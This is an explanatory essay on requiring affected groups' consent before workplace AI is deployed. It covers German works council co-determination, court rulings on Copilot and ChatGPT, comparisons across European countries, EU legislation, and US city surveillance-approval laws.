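# Requiring the consent of affected groups before an AI system is deployed

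## What a consent gate is and how co-determination works

A consent gate is a rule that an AI system may not go into use until a named body of the people it affects has agreed, or a tribunal has agreed in that body's place. The longest record of such a rule comes from German workplaces. For example, a German employer usually may not introduce an AI assistant that drafts documents and writes meeting minutes until the works council agrees. The employees of a workplace elect the works council (*Betriebsrat*) to represent them to the employer. Co-determination is the council's legal right to decide certain matters jointly with the employer.

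*Transforming into an AI-first Frontier Firm in partnership with our works councils* (2026) describes Microsoft's own experience of this process with Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. The company's German works council worried that someone could use Copilot to judge individual employees, for instance by asking it to rank the people in a meeting by performance. Carsten Schleicher, who chairs the council, recalled that the earliest tools of this kind lacked guardrails and would answer anything, including questions about religion or ethnicity. Microsoft responded with what it calls a tolerance phase, a controlled rollout in countries including Germany, France and the Netherlands. Some council members were among the first users, and their criticism went to the engineers. The phase ended in spring 2025, and Microsoft's employees worldwide may now use Copilot. Microsoft wrote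 this account for customers who have works councils of their own and doesn't give the terms of the final agreement, so the case is better evidence of a council's objections than of the concessions it can win.

Whether a gate like this is worth having depends on what it catches, how it fails and whether it scales to general-purpose models, and the Copilot case bears on all three. The council objected to using Copilot to rank colleagues, which Microsoft's own principles for responsible AI already ruled out. Employees were using Copilot before the final approval, which may have been a sensible trial or may have made a refusal harder. Scaling is in question because general-purpose models can do many tasks, sit inside many products and change often. Copilot was followed by software agents that employees build for themselves. Microsoft now generally takes the platform for building them to its works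 councils, and in some countries leaves it to the employee to seek approval for a sensitive agent.

### The ladder of rights

Employee representatives hold rights of very different strength, and loose talk of "participation" or "a say" hides the differences. For AI projects in Germany alone, the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists fourteen entries and marks only five of them as co-determination. Most of these rights come from the Works Constitution Act of 1972, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English as the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), the later date being that of a reissue. In rising order of strength, the ladder looks like this:

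| Right | What the employer must do | Example | Consent gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the representatives in good time and hand over documents | Plans to use AI in working procedures (section 90(1) of the German Act) | No |
| Consultation | Hear their views, then decide alone | Effects of those plans on employees' work (section 90(2)) | No |
| Consent that a tribunal can replace | Obtain agreement, or a ruling in its place | Monitoring technology (section 87(1) no. 6) | Yes |
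| Absolute veto | Obtain agreement, with no substitute for it | Control systems that affect human dignity (section 96 of Austria's Labour Constitution Act) | Yes |

A duty to inform or consult can slow an employer down, but the employer may go ahead once it has listened, even where the penalty for skipping the step is severe. A German employer must hear the works council before every dismissal, and a notice given without that hearing is void. The Act classes this rule as co-determination, although it requires only a hearing. Anyone comparing countries also has to check what each rule requires, whatever its label. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a toolkit for heads of personnel, contrasts the German co-determination right with the duties to inform and consult in France and the United Kingdom, where the employer can overrule an objection.

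In Germany, if the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation committee, a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose ruling replaces the missing agreement. Brenscheidt calls the German right a veto, which is therefore a little too strong. True vetoes are rarer, but Austria has one for control measures and technical control systems that affect human dignity. Using them is unlawful without a works agreement, a binding written contract between employer and works council, according to the summary in *Austria* (2023) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions.

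Gates also differ in whether silence counts as consent. A German company with more than twenty voting employees needs the works council's consent to hire someone, but the council may refuse only on grounds listed in the Act, and if it says nothing for a week, the law treats it as having agreed. Section 87 contains neither a list of grounds nor a deadline. An undecided council therefore holds up a piece of software as effectively as one that has refused, at least until someone calls in the conciliation committee.

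### How a works council comes about and what it may do

Works councils go back to the Weimar Republic. According to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025), a 1920 Act gave employee representatives rights to information and consultation, a 1952 Act resumed that tradition after the war, and a 1972 Act made the councils much stronger.

Employees can elect a council in any workplace that normally has at least five permanent employees who can vote. Everyone aged 16 or over may vote, including agency workers assigned there for more than three months. Candidates must be at least 18 and have six months' service. The ballot is secret, and regular elections take place every four years between March and May. Larger workforces have larger councils, with three members for 21 to 50 voters and 35 members for 7,001 to 9,000 employees. A workplace without a council has no consent gate. If the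 company also has no higher-level council that can start the election process, three employees or a trade union can call a meeting to start it.

The council is legally separate from the trade unions, though unions may put up lists of candidates and many council members belong to one. Unions can strike, but the Act forbids industrial action between works council and employer. It requires the two to meet at least once a month with "an earnest desire to reach agreement" and to work for the good of the employees and of the establishment. Because it cannot strike, a council's bargaining power comes almost entirely from the matters on which the employer legally needs its agreement.

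The works council and the employer sign a works agreement, which applies directly to every employee it covers. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice unless they have agreed otherwise, but in matters where the conciliation committee could rule, the old terms stay in force until new ones replace them. An employer therefore cannot drop the conditions it accepted for a monitoring system just by giving notice.

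### Section 87(1) no. 6

Most German disputes about software concern a provision that gives the works council co-determination over introducing and using "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The provision is one item in a list of fourteen subjects.

Monitoring by machine got its own entry because the legislature considered it different in kind from monitoring by a supervisor. Luther's *Perennial issue* (2021), a law firm article that otherwise opposes the way courts apply the rule, explains that a device can collect and process far more data than a person can, and that employees often cannot tell whether or how it is monitoring them. The rule protects employees' personal rights, so the Federal Labour Court treats it as a right of defence. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* illustrates this with electronic time recording. If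 the employer decides to introduce such a system, the works council has a say in its form.

Section 87(1) no. 6 does not mention artificial intelligence. The legislature has since added AI to other parts of the Act: the duty to inform and consult on working procedures, the council's right to call in an expert, and the rules on guidelines for selecting staff. But it left no. 6 as a rule about monitoring devices. An AI assistant needs consent under this rule because it can record what people do. The Federal Labour Court has long treated that as enough, even when the employer does not want to monitor anyone. In *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, the law firm CMS uses Copilot as its prominent example and expects the right to apply regularly, both to stand-alone AI systems and to ordinary software with AI components. Covington points out that the same product typically falls outside section 95, the rule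 on selection guidelines, because an assistant that summarises and drafts does not choose whom to hire or dismiss.

This provision requires consent only for systems that record information about their users, so it leaves out much of what people fear from AI at work. Microsoft's council also worried about false answers, but a tool that gave false answers and recorded nothing about its users would not need consent under it. When a system does need consent, the council can negotiate over its other concerns too, because it can withhold that consent.

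### Seats on company boards

Germans also use the word co-determination for a separate arrangement, employee representation on supervisory boards, and writers on the subject often cite evidence about one to support claims about the other. Larger companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives and reviews the annual accounts. The metalworkers' union IG Metall explains in *Employees Have a Say* (2026) that employees of corporations with more than 500 staff elect some of the board's members, a third in companies with up to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones. Even where employees hold half the seats, management's side normally keeps its majority because it appoints the chair, who has a double vote. The union complains that boards use that vote too often.

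Employee directors may influence who runs a company and what it invests in, but their seats do not give them the power a works council has under section 87 to hold back a particular piece of software until it agrees. IG Metall credits co-determination with better wages, more training, higher productivity and often better returns, drawing on a research overview from the Böckler Foundation, which is itself close to the unions. The union makes these claims for employee directors and works councils together, so someone deciding whether to set up a consent gate needs to know which of the two the underlying studies examined. Findings that companies with employee directors invest more or less would be weak evidence about whether works councils delay software, and therefore weak evidence for or against a gate.

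### Why a collective body, and not each employee

Employers in the EU may not be able to rely on each employee clicking "I agree", although that would be simpler. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent counts only if a person gives it freely. According to the regulation's preamble, this is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and whoever wants the data. The EU's data protection authorities regard employment as such a case, because few people can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences.

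Equal power between employer and employee would not solve the whole problem. An assistant that transcribes a meeting records everyone who speaks, and a colleague who has declined to use it can still be included in someone else's ranking. Employees are safe from such a system only if they can stop it or change how it works for everyone, which an individual opt-out does not let them do.

The Act forbids anyone to obstruct works council members or put them at a disadvantage because of their office, so a council can refuse at less risk than a lone employee. The employer also cannot bypass the council by collecting employees' signatures, since employees can waive rights they hold under a works agreement only if the council consents. But a council that approves an assistant approves it for the whole workforce, including people who would have refused.

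### The case for a gate and the case against

The people who work under a system know things about it that managers do not, such as how a team leader will really use a dashboard or which figures put careful workers at a disadvantage. Consultation could in principle reveal this knowledge, but the argument for a gate is that managers have more reason to act on it when ignoring it can have serious consequences. In Germany, a council that the employer has bypassed may ask a court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already running, and a court may find, as Covington warns employers, that staff did not have to follow instructions based on it. *Zwingende Mitbestimmungsrechte des Betriebsrats ausbauen* (Ince, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), a motion to the German parliament from the party Die Linke, bases its case on power alone, calling binding co-determination a democratic counterweight to the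 structural dominance of capital in the workplace. That argument would justify a gate even if employees had no special knowledge of the system, but it would also justify requiring their consent for almost anything a company does.

Employers' main objection is delay. CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026) describes significant hold-ups for software updates, new IT and above all AI, and companies that give up on digital projects rather than negotiate. CMS writes from the perspective of companies and gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear, but such delays are plausible because section 87 sets no deadline. Another complaint is that councils pursue their own interests, and Luther accuses some of exercising the right purely for its own sake. Whether or not that is true, a council answers to the workforce that elects it, and a recruitment system also affects job applicants,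 who have no vote.

Another objection is that councils lack expertise. Brenscheidt notes that they often don't know enough to assess an AI system and depend on the employer for documents, and that the vendor may not have told the employer much either. Based on the Austrian experience, I think this is the most serious objection, because it can support either side of the argument.

Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance* found that employees and works councils in Austria did not fully use the law on electronic monitoring, often because they lacked the expertise. A council that cannot judge a system may block it out of suspicion or approve it without proper scrutiny, and employers complain only about the blocking.

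German politicians have taken up the complaint about speed. In July 2026 the governing coalition promised in the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) to make it simpler and faster to introduce software and updates "in line with" the works council's co-determination rights. It asked unions and employers for proposals by mid-October. In September the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Arbeitgeber* (2026) that employers wanted to restrict and speed up the councils' involvement in certain cases. By early December the national confederations of unions and employers had agreed on a common position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of co-determination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

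## Deciding which AI systems need consent

A works council can refuse only the systems that an employer has to bring to it. The trigger, meaning the legal or contractual test that decides whether a system needs consent, can depend on what the system reveals about employees, on how dangerous its use is, or on whether it contains AI. German law relies mainly on a monitoring test, and fifty years of court rulings show fairly precisely what such a test covers.

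### From "intended" to "objectively suitable"

Under section 87(1) no. 6, a device needs consent if it is objectively suitable for monitoring employees, even if it was meant for something else. The German text refers to devices *bestimmt* ("intended" or "designed") to monitor employees. Taken literally, this would hardly ever include an AI assistant, because companies buy writing assistants for other reasons. The Federal Labour Court abandoned the literal reading in 1975 (BAGE 27, 256), in a dispute about *Produktographen*, recorders that logged when production machines ran and when they stood still. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) applies the court's test to AI.

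There is good reason to ignore an employer's intention, because it is hard to prove and can change once the device is in place. A manager could later use a maintenance log to find out who takes long breaks. A test based on what the device can do lets the council negotiate before that happens. But it also covers a great deal of software whose owners have no interest in watching anyone.

Later rulings extended the rule to more systems. In 1984 the court applied it to a computer system that evaluated reports filled in by service technicians, so a system can need consent even if it doesn't collect the data itself. In 2018 an employer that kept attendance records in Excel argued that there must be some minimum threshold below which a program needs no consent. The Federal Labour Court rejected the argument because it considered it settled that the right has no such threshold.

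Consent is still required only if a device gathers or evaluates the information, so a supervisor's handwritten notes don't count. The information must also be about identifiable people, or about a group so small that pressure on the group reaches each member. A dashboard that shows only how many calls a department of two hundred answered would need no consent under this rule. But Covington warns employers that a newly elected works council can claim the right for systems introduced before the workplace had a council.

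### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The first German court to rule on ChatGPT at work found a gap in this wide test. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), wanted its staff to try generative AI and published guidelines on its intranet. The law firm Littler reports that interested employees had to open private accounts at their own expense and reach ChatGPT through a web browser. Freshfields writes that the employer "directed" them to use it, but most accounts, including Loschelder (2024), describe the use as voluntary. The group works council, which represents employees across several companies of a group, asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an urgent order to forbid the use of ChatGPT and similar tools and to make the employer take the guidelines down.

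The court refused on 16 January 2024. On monitoring, it reasoned that the employer had not installed ChatGPT on its own systems and received no information about who used it, when or for what. The rule protects employees from pressure from their employer, and this employer could not see the usage data that OpenAI might well record.

A browser on a company computer can record which sites an employee visits, which gave the council a possible argument against this reasoning. But the council had already exercised its right through a group works agreement on browsers, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains, and the court saw no basis for requiring its consent again. The guidelines also required employees to label work they had produced with AI, which gave the employer something to check. This did not help the council either, because the labelling was done by employees rather than by the tool.

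The council had also invoked the entries in section 87 on workplace conduct and health protection, but the court rejected both arguments, Employment Law Worldview reports. On conduct, it relied on an old distinction in German labour law, under which a council has a say over rules on how employees behave towards each other and the company, such as dress codes, but not over instructions on how to do their work. The court counted the ChatGPT guidelines as instructions on how to do the work. Employers would be unwise to rely on this part of the ruling. Covington's overview of July 2026 still advises them to agree clear rules on the use of AI with the council beforehand, and rates the risk of not doing so as high.

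The Hamburg decision comes from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and other courts need not follow it. Freshfields would limit it to cases where the employer neither receives usage data nor could obtain them from the provider by agreement. That would exclude the ordinary business licence, under which a company's administrators manage the accounts. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues make the same distinction in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a later guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, and cite the decision for the exception in which the employer has no access to employees' data.

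The Federal Labour Court itself has not narrowed its reading of no. 6. In July 2024 it applied the provision to headsets in a clothing shop because supervisors could listen in on employees talking to each other, even though the system stored nothing. In the Hamburg case, a record might have existed, but the employer could not see it. Together, the cases suggest that the employer's access matters more than recording.

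Under the Hamburg exception, a company must ask the works council if it buys a business version of an assistant with a contract that protects its data, but not if it lets employees paste their work into private accounts, at least when a browser agreement is already in place. This is awkward because the second arrangement is probably less safe for confidential information and leaves employees to pay for the accounts. A new trigger could avoid this problem if it depended on the employer's decision to permit or encourage a tool.

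### When AI writes the selection guidelines

German employers need the works council's agreement for selection guidelines, the general criteria for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. In 2021 the legislature added section 95(2a), which explicitly applies this requirement when employers use AI to draw up the guidelines.

Such guidelines already needed consent before 2021, so the addition mainly stops an employer from arguing that criteria proposed by a machine are not its own. If a personnel department asks a chatbot for a points scheme to decide who will lose their job, the scheme needs the works council's consent, just as it would if the department had written it.

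A model that applies criteria is a harder case. Covington reads section 95 as covering such models too, and gives the example of a tool that filters employees for the *Sozialauswahl*, the selection by age, length of service and similar factors that German law requires before redundancies. A model that has learned to rank applicants from past hiring decisions fits the section less easily, because nobody may have written its criteria down. People can also dispute whether a program is AI, since the Act doesn't define the term.

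Employees in German public offices elect staff councils under a separate federal law, which has no clauses on AI. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the omission surprised some observers, who already want the legislature to amend the law. But the law gives staff councils a say over monitoring technology in almost the same words as section 87. An AI assistant with usage logs can therefore need consent in a ministry, as it does in a factory.

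### Four systems under the German rules

Suppose a company licenses a writing assistant, and its administrators can see who used it and when. The system clearly needs consent under no. 6, even if the company keeps the logs only to check its bill. If the company removed its own access to the usage data, the assistant could fall outside no. 6.

A shift scheduler is in some ways better covered, because it falls under several entries of section 87 at once. No. 2 gives the council a say over when the working day begins and ends and how hours are spread across the week. Gehrmann and colleagues add no. 5 for a tool that plans holidays. If the scheduler also uses individual sales figures or absences, no. 6 applies as well. The right under no. 2 covers the working hours themselves, so the council can bargain about night shifts and notice periods as well as who may see the data. It has this right whether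 a person, ordinary software or an AI system draws up the rota.

The third system is a chatbot that answers customers and replaces most of a call centre. Its conversations are between a customer and a machine, so they usually contain no information about how employees work. No. 6 could still apply if, for instance, the chatbot hands difficult calls to remaining staff and times how long they take. It can also apply to customers' comments about employees. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court found that a blood donation service needed consent for a Facebook page function that let visitors post such comments. An employer could design the chatbot to avoid both problems, and would then need no consent under no. 6 for the change that eliminates people's jobs.

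The Act has other rules for job losses. The employer must inform and consult the council about the plan. If the change is large enough to count as an "operational change", the two sides must also negotiate a reconciliation of interests, an agreement on whether, when and how the change will happen. Covington points out that the council cannot enforce such an agreement, but it can enforce a social plan, which typically provides severance pay. An employer that skips the negotiations may owe compensation, and some courts may block the change until the negotiations take place, though Covington calls such injunctions controversial. The council can thus make replacing workers slower and more expensive, which may well change an employer's mind, but it cannot prevent the job losses if the employer is willing to pay.

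The last system is a triage tool in a hospital's emergency department that rates some seriously ill patients as non-urgent. If nurses log in under their own names and the software records when they overrule it, the hospital needs the works council's consent because of what the tool reveals about the nurses. If the tool keeps no information about staff, the danger to patients doesn't make consent necessary. The entry on health protection in section 87 doesn't require consent here either, since it concerns employees' health.

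Even when a triage tool needs the council's consent, the council has only indirect power over its accuracy. If the council withholds consent until the hospital deals with the risk to patients, the dispute may go to a conciliation committee, which can impose terms only on matters that the council's right of consent covers. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in December 2024 the Regional Labour Court of Hesse held that councils cannot enforce data protection law under no. 6, although they often ask for terms on where data are stored and when the employer must delete them. Patient safety is presumably outside the right too.

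The German test reliably covers surveillance, but job loss mainly triggers consultation, and harm to customers or patients triggers nothing by itself. Yet in the Bitkom survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, customer contact was the most common field of AI use at 88 percent, compared with 14 percent for personnel departments. Systems in either field can log employees' work, which could bring them under the test, but the test is least able to address the worst effects of those that talk to customers.

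### Triggers in other countries

Other European countries share the same concern about surveillance but use different tests to decide which systems need consent. They differ just as much in who may overrule the employees' side.

| Country and rule | What triggers it | Who can override a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Works Constitution Act, section 87(1) no. 6 | A device objectively suitable for monitoring employees | Conciliation committee |
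| Austria, Labour Constitution Act, section 96 | A control system that affects human dignity | Nobody |
| Austria, Labour Constitution Act, section 96a | Automated processing of staff data beyond basic details, and certain systems for assessing employees | Conciliation board |
| Netherlands, Works Councils Act, article 27 | Rules on staff data, or on systems aimed at or suitable for monitoring | A judge |
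| Italy, Workers' Statute, article 4 | Equipment that makes remote monitoring possible, except work tools and attendance recorders | Labour inspectorate |
| Sweden, Co-Determination Act, section 11 | An important change in the business or in working conditions | No consent needed: the employer decides after negotiating |

Article 27 of the Dutch statute expressly covers arrangements "aimed at or suitable for" monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance, a scope that German judges reached only by interpreting their own statute. A Dutch employer that is refused consent can ask a judge for permission. The judge may grant it if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty business reasons require the employer's decision.

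Austria sorts control measures by how intrusive they are. A measure that violates human dignity is unlawful even if the works council agrees to it. The council can veto measures that affect dignity without violating it, and in 2006 the Austrian Supreme Court ruled that clocking in by fingerprint scan was one of these. Many office systems will be less intrusive and fall under section 96a, where a conciliation board can replace the council's consent. The dignity test limits the veto to the worst cases, but it also makes the veto hard to predict, because the employer and council must first agree on how degrading a system is.

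Italian employers need an agreement with union representatives, or failing that the labour inspectorate's authorisation, before they install equipment that could monitor employees remotely. Since a 2015 reform, this requirement has not applied to the tools employees use to do their work. An employer can argue that an AI writing assistant is such a tool. If that argument succeeds, the requirement does not cover the kind of software that German works councils are now negotiating over.

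In Sweden, an employer bound by a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before deciding on any important change, whether or not it involves monitoring. Replacing a call centre with a chatbot would surely count. The rule therefore covers the job losses that no. 6 misses, but the employer may go ahead once the negotiations are over. Sweden's rule has the widest trigger in the table but gives the weakest right, while Austria's absolute veto has one of the narrowest triggers. Lawmakers probably find it easier to grant a veto when it applies to few decisions.

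### Monitoring tests, risk lists and "any AI" tests

A risk list names the uses that lawmakers consider dangerous. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk category includes systems for recruiting and assessing staff, for decisions on promotion and dismissal, and for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. The category also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so it would cover the faulty hospital tool that the German test misses. The Act does not require consent for these uses. According to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, it only requires employers to inform workers before they use a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. But a legislature could add a right to consent for the uses on the same list.

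Such a requirement would share the list's weaknesses. The list puts software that places targeted job advertisements in the same class as software that helps decide whom to dismiss, but replacing call-centre workers would not by itself put a chatbot on the list. The list also covers employment systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes, which raises the problem the German court dealt with in 1975. General-purpose assistants aren't sold as tools for ranking colleagues, but a team leader can ask one to do that, as Microsoft's works council feared with Copilot. An employer that officially adopted the assistant for this purpose might well come under the high-risk rules, but a manager's private question would be hard to catch. A test of what the system is suitable for handles this case better.

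Lists of covered systems can also shrink. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both European trade union officials, object to a change made in May 2026, when an EU simplification law, the Digital Omnibus, took machinery and its AI safety components out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement safeguards into the rules on machinery. The paper's example of the risk is a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. If a consent requirement depends on a list that someone else maintains, a whole class of systems can stop needing consent without a decision by anybody who set up the requirement.

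The simplest rule would require consent for any AI. It would have covered ChatGPT in Hamburg, with or without private accounts, as well as the call centre chatbot and the triage tool. It would also cover many uses that employees have little reason to care about. Gehrmann and colleagues describe, for example, detecting faulty parts, planning routes and processing invoices. Some of these uses will change somebody's job, but a council that had to approve all of them would have less time for the ones that matter. The burden would also grow quickly. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), 42 percent of small and medium-sized EU companies in a survey reported in October 2026 already used AI or algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess staff.

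An "any AI" test also misses some software that can harm workers. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the AI Act doesn't apply to management software that falls outside its definition of AI, and a consent rule built on that definition would have the same gap. A scheduler that follows fixed rules can give a single parent only late shifts as easily as one that has learned to do so from data. The rule would also give employers a reason to describe their software as something other than AI.

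A monitoring test avoids arguments about technology and can reach general-purpose systems, which is an advantage now that one model does many jobs. Its weakness is that it treats the flow of data as a stand-in for harm. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly criticize data protection law because a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The German Act partly makes up for this weakness with a separate right over working hours, which depends on how a decision affects employees, regardless of the software used.

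That right is probably the better model for covering more than surveillance. Someone designing a consent rule could keep the suitability test for monitoring and also require consent for other effects, such as the loss of a given share of jobs or a role in decisions about patients' safety. But these effects are harder to establish in advance than logging. Anyone can check before a launch whether an assistant stores user names, whereas even the employer may not know how many jobs a chatbot will replace, and has a reason to guess low.

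### The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could give all EU countries common rules on algorithmic management. Unions and employers had from 20 July to 28 September 2026 to respond to its plans in five areas, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Its plans for AI aim to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. On 1 December the proposal was still unpublished, and 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters in Brussels to press their demands, the building workers' federation EFBWW reported. Once the Commission adopts the proposal, the European Parliament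 and the member states' governments will still have to agree on a text.

Even the form of the Act was undecided in the summer. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) said in August that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose a single directive or several separate laws. In a July statement carried by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that the Commission often listed non-legislative measures as options. However, Agence Europe reported that the Commission had repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, subject to the outcome of the consultation, in an earlier letter to Parliament.

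Nothing published so far points to a consent right. In December 2025, Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management, and by Pape's account it wanted transparency, human oversight, data protection, and information and consultation for workers. Independent proposals have been similarly limited. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a set of eight policy options published at Oxford, would ban automated dismissal and some kinds of monitoring. It would also give representatives access to data within their existing rights to information and consultation, but none of the options would let them refuse a system.

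Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence, so collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. Bargaining would be stronger than consultation, but it can hold up deployment only if the employer must wait for an agreement or for a ruling that replaces it. Pape reports that the employers' federation, BusinessEurope, instead warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

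EU directives on working conditions normally set minimum standards, and countries may keep rules that protect workers better. A Quality Jobs Act that required consultation rather than consent would therefore leave the German and Austrian consent rights in place, but would not oblige countries without such rights to create them.

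## Deciding whose consent counts

A trigger for consent has no effect where nobody holds the right to refuse, as in most German workplaces. In 2024, only 7 percent of eligible workplaces had a works council, according to WSI (2026), the research institute of the Böckler Foundation. Councils are far more common in large workplaces, so those 7 percent employed 37 percent of the staff.

Both figures come from an employer survey that Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025) analysed. Drawing on their study, Böckler Impuls' *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025) reports that the share of employees with a council has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1996, and that 42 percent now have neither a council nor a collective agreement. WSI points out that no authority can demand an election if nobody starts one or the employer obstructs it. Evidence about the German consent requirement therefore comes mostly from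 large employers, and a small firm can usually install the same AI assistant without asking anyone.

### Workers managed by an app

Some workers who want a works council are not allowed to elect one where they work. Couriers for a German food delivery company had elected their own councils in cities such as Braunschweig, Kiel and Bremen, according to heise online's *Federal Labor Court*. On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court decided three cases about the company, which runs what Eurofound (2026) calls a hub-and-spoke model. Its hub cities have administrative staff and local managers. In its "remote cities", riders get instructions through an app, while people elsewhere handle hiring, shift planning and discipline. The court ruled that a remote city is not a workplace under the Works Constitution Act, so its riders cannot hold their own election. They belong to the workforce of the responsible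 hub city, according to a press release by the law firm Kliemt (2026).

The regional courts had already reasoned that a works council needs someone to negotiate with, and that only a human manager with authority on the spot can fill that role. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) adds that the legislature left the definition of a workplace unchanged when it reformed the Act in 2021, although it added provisions on AI to other sections.

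The ruling makes some sense, since a council in Kiel gains little from a right to negotiate if no manager there has the authority to agree to anything. But an employer that hands more of its managers' work to software needs fewer managers on site, so under this ruling the people managed by that software are less likely to have a council nearby. The riders can still vote in the hub city, but they may be a minority there, and their representatives may never see the streets they ride on.

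Outsourcing can remove even that vote. Lieferando planned to move 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and bogus self-employed workers, according to a statement from its couriers' general works council published in The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026). A subcontractor's employees could elect their own council, but it would negotiate with a firm that may have no control over the app.

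### Affected people outside the workforce

Even a workplace with an active council leaves out many people whom its software affects.

| Group | How an AI system can affect them | Why they have no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | It ranks or rejects them | They do not work there yet |
| Freelancers and subcontractors' staff | It assigns, times or replaces their work | Their contract is with someone else, or is not an employment contract |
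| Data labellers, who mark up text and images for training | It creates their work, some of it disturbing, and may later replace them | Another company usually employs them, often abroad |
| Customers and patients | It refuses a claim, sets a price or misjudges a symptom | They are not employees |
| The public | It records passers-by or spreads false information | They may have no dealings with the company at all |

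This matters more because employees' interests don't always match everyone else's. They do when a nurse objects to an unreliable triage tool, since she is protecting patients as well as herself. But suppose an insurer wants software to decide small claims. Its staff would be glad to stop spending their days on the phone with angry customers. The company offers the works council three years without dismissals, a bonus paid out of the savings and a promise to keep no records of individual performance. In trials, the software rejects six valid claims in a hundred, compared with three when staff decided them.

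The council has every reason to accept, because everything it has won goes to the people who elected it, while the extra mistakes harm customers. It would be odd to blame the council, since its job is to represent employees. But the insurer can now tell critics that the system went through co-determination, and customers may be worse off than if nobody had agreed to anything. Staff might also block a system that would help customers, such as a chatbot that answers them at three in the morning, because it would eliminate the night shift's jobs.

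Lawmakers and unions have tried several ways to give a say to people who have no works council to represent them. Three have a long enough record to learn from, although only the performers' contracts were written with AI in mind.

### City councils and police surveillance

More than twenty US cities and counties require their elected council to approve surveillance technology before the police or other departments use it. The department first writes a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy for its use. In some cities, an advisory body then reviews both, usually in public, before the council votes. In Berkeley, California, the municipal code's *City Council Approval Requirement* applies before the city accepts a grant to buy a device, and again before a department uses an approved device in a new way. Emergencies are exempt.

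The council's refusal is binding, but the advisory body's is not, even though that body is the part of the process meant to represent the people under surveillance. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* examines the four cities that had such a body by early 2022. As the title suggests, he wants the police to lose these tools altogether, so he sets a demanding standard, but the records he collected are useful even to readers who don't share that aim.

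| City | Advisory body | Record up to early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Working group with seven seats, four of them filled | Council approved 8 police technologies and refused none |
| Berkeley | Civilian police oversight board | Board approved all 4 technologies it reviewed |
| San Francisco | Eight-member board, nearly all city officials | 2 of 44 police technologies had a policy, both approved unanimously |
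| Oakland | Nine volunteer privacy commissioners | Council banned predictive policing and biometric surveillance after the commission proposed it |

Figures for California as a whole look similar. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to pass such a law, counts one permanent rejection under seven ordinances. One county had written policies for more than 130 types of technology and the other six places had about ten each, so the refusal rate was roughly one in 190. The fact sheet offers this as proof that the laws are practical, while Southerland sees similar numbers as a sign of rubber-stamping.

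The refusals alone don't support either reading. The fact sheet also reports that councils sent back several proposals and that most policies were adopted after a few amendments. Some plans never reached a vote. In Oakland, a chamber of commerce wanted $75,000 for cameras in Chinatown that would share footage with the police. The chamber withdrew the plan after the privacy commission made clear it would not recommend approval, and the money went to street lighting. A police department may also decide not to request a device because it expects a refusal, and a count of refusals would not include that decision.

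It is unclear how much the amendments achieve. Seattle's working group wanted the police to use licence-plate readers only for criminal investigations and to delete the data after 45 days instead of 90. It got the restriction on use but not the earlier deletion. One member told Southerland that the council often rejected the group's recommendations, and the law did not require it to explain why.

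The advisory bodies had few resources. In Seattle, volunteers had to check a 353-page policy for licence-plate readers on patrol cars. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that Oakland's nine commissioners had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. Their chair eventually sued the city over missing documents. Public hearings did not make up for this. On average, nine members of the public commented on each technology in Seattle, and the city's own review found that most participants were white and came from neighbourhoods with no particular reason to fear too much surveillance.

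The police also benefited from delay. Most of the devices under review were already in use, and San Francisco let the police keep using them until the review was finished. A model law drafted by campaigners would have stopped the use of any existing device that the council had not approved within 180 days, but none of the four cities adopted that rule. In Germany, by contrast, new software has to wait for the works council's decision.

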